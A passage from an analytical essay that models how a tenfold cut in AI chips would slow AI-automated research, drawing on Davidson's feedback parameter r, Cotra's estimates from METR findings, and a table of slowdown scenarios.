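Davidson uses a number called *r* to describe whether automated research would speed up or fade out:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The equation for algorithmic progress in the section on task length shows why it matters. With *I* for all research inputs together, it becomes

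growth of *A* ∝ *I*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

As before, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *λ* measures how much extra input helps and *β* how much harder new improvements become to find. When growth is steady, *r* equals *λ*/*β*. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, *I* rises in proportion to *A*, and

growth of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

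If *r* is above 1, *λ* is larger than *β* and every improvement makes the next one come faster. With *β* equal to 1 and *r* equal to 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the one before. With *r* at 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent more time.

Past data can make *r* look too high because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. In Davidson's made-up example from earlier, efficiency rose 3.3-fold a year but would have risen only 2.5-fold with training compute held fixed. If research inputs tripled every year, correcting for this would lower *r* from 1.09 to 0.83. Davidson expects the real correction to be small and wants AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

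### Would a cut slow AI researchers more, or less?

A tenfold cut in chips slows everything in the equation by a factor of 10^*λ*, because it leaves a tenth of the research input at any given level of efficiency. It doesn't change *r*. In Davidson's chart of possible futures, efficiency shoots upward within five to eight months of full automation if *r* is above 1. With a tenth of the chips, that would take 16 to 25 months if *λ* is 0.5, and four to nearly seven years if *λ* is 1. A cut may therefore hurt more once AI does the research, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to think.

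The counterargument is that AI may improve efficiency so much that a tenfold cut hardly matters. Some curves in the same chart pass a millionfold improvement within a year. A tenfold cut after a thousandfold gain would still leave developers with a hundred times their original effective compute.

Cotra's analysis of the METR findings allows a rough estimate of how much more researchers must get done for AI to double the pace of progress at present, when people and AI systems work together. Training compute also contributes to progress, so to double the overall pace, AI must have made algorithms improve more than twice as fast. The size of that speed-up is uncertain, so Cotra uses a range of two to three times. In a simple economic model, research effort is the square root of the product of experiment compute and labor, so with the same compute, researchers would have to get four to nine times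 as much done. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra raises this to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

The table applies a tenfold cut to this model, which assumes that efficiency tripled every year before AI helped and that its logarithmic growth rate is proportional to research effort. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of research and the feedback that *r* describes.

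| Situation | Experiment compute | Research labor | Research effort | Time for algorithms to make up a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helped, no cut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 years |
| With AI help, no cut | 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 8 months |
| Cut in experiment compute only | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 years |
| Cut in experiments and in AI help | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 6.6 years |

If the company keeps its AI assistants running, their help cancels out the loss of experiment compute, and research is as fast as it was before AI took part. If the assistants lose their chips too, research slows to a tenth of its speed just before the cut.

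Which of these happens depends largely on what the company decides to protect. AI assistants need a lot of compute. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026, and the heaviest users used $23,000 worth. But a company that uses half its compute for inference could turn away customers to keep its researchers' assistants running. I think most developers would try this at first, so for a year or so a cut would probably look more like the third row than the fourth. This would get harder once the lost revenue began to limit their research spending.

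METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. However, Anthropic's compute is growing quickly, so this doesn't show what would happen if compute shrank. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report. That analysis might have shown how much of the recent acceleration depends on having more chips every month.
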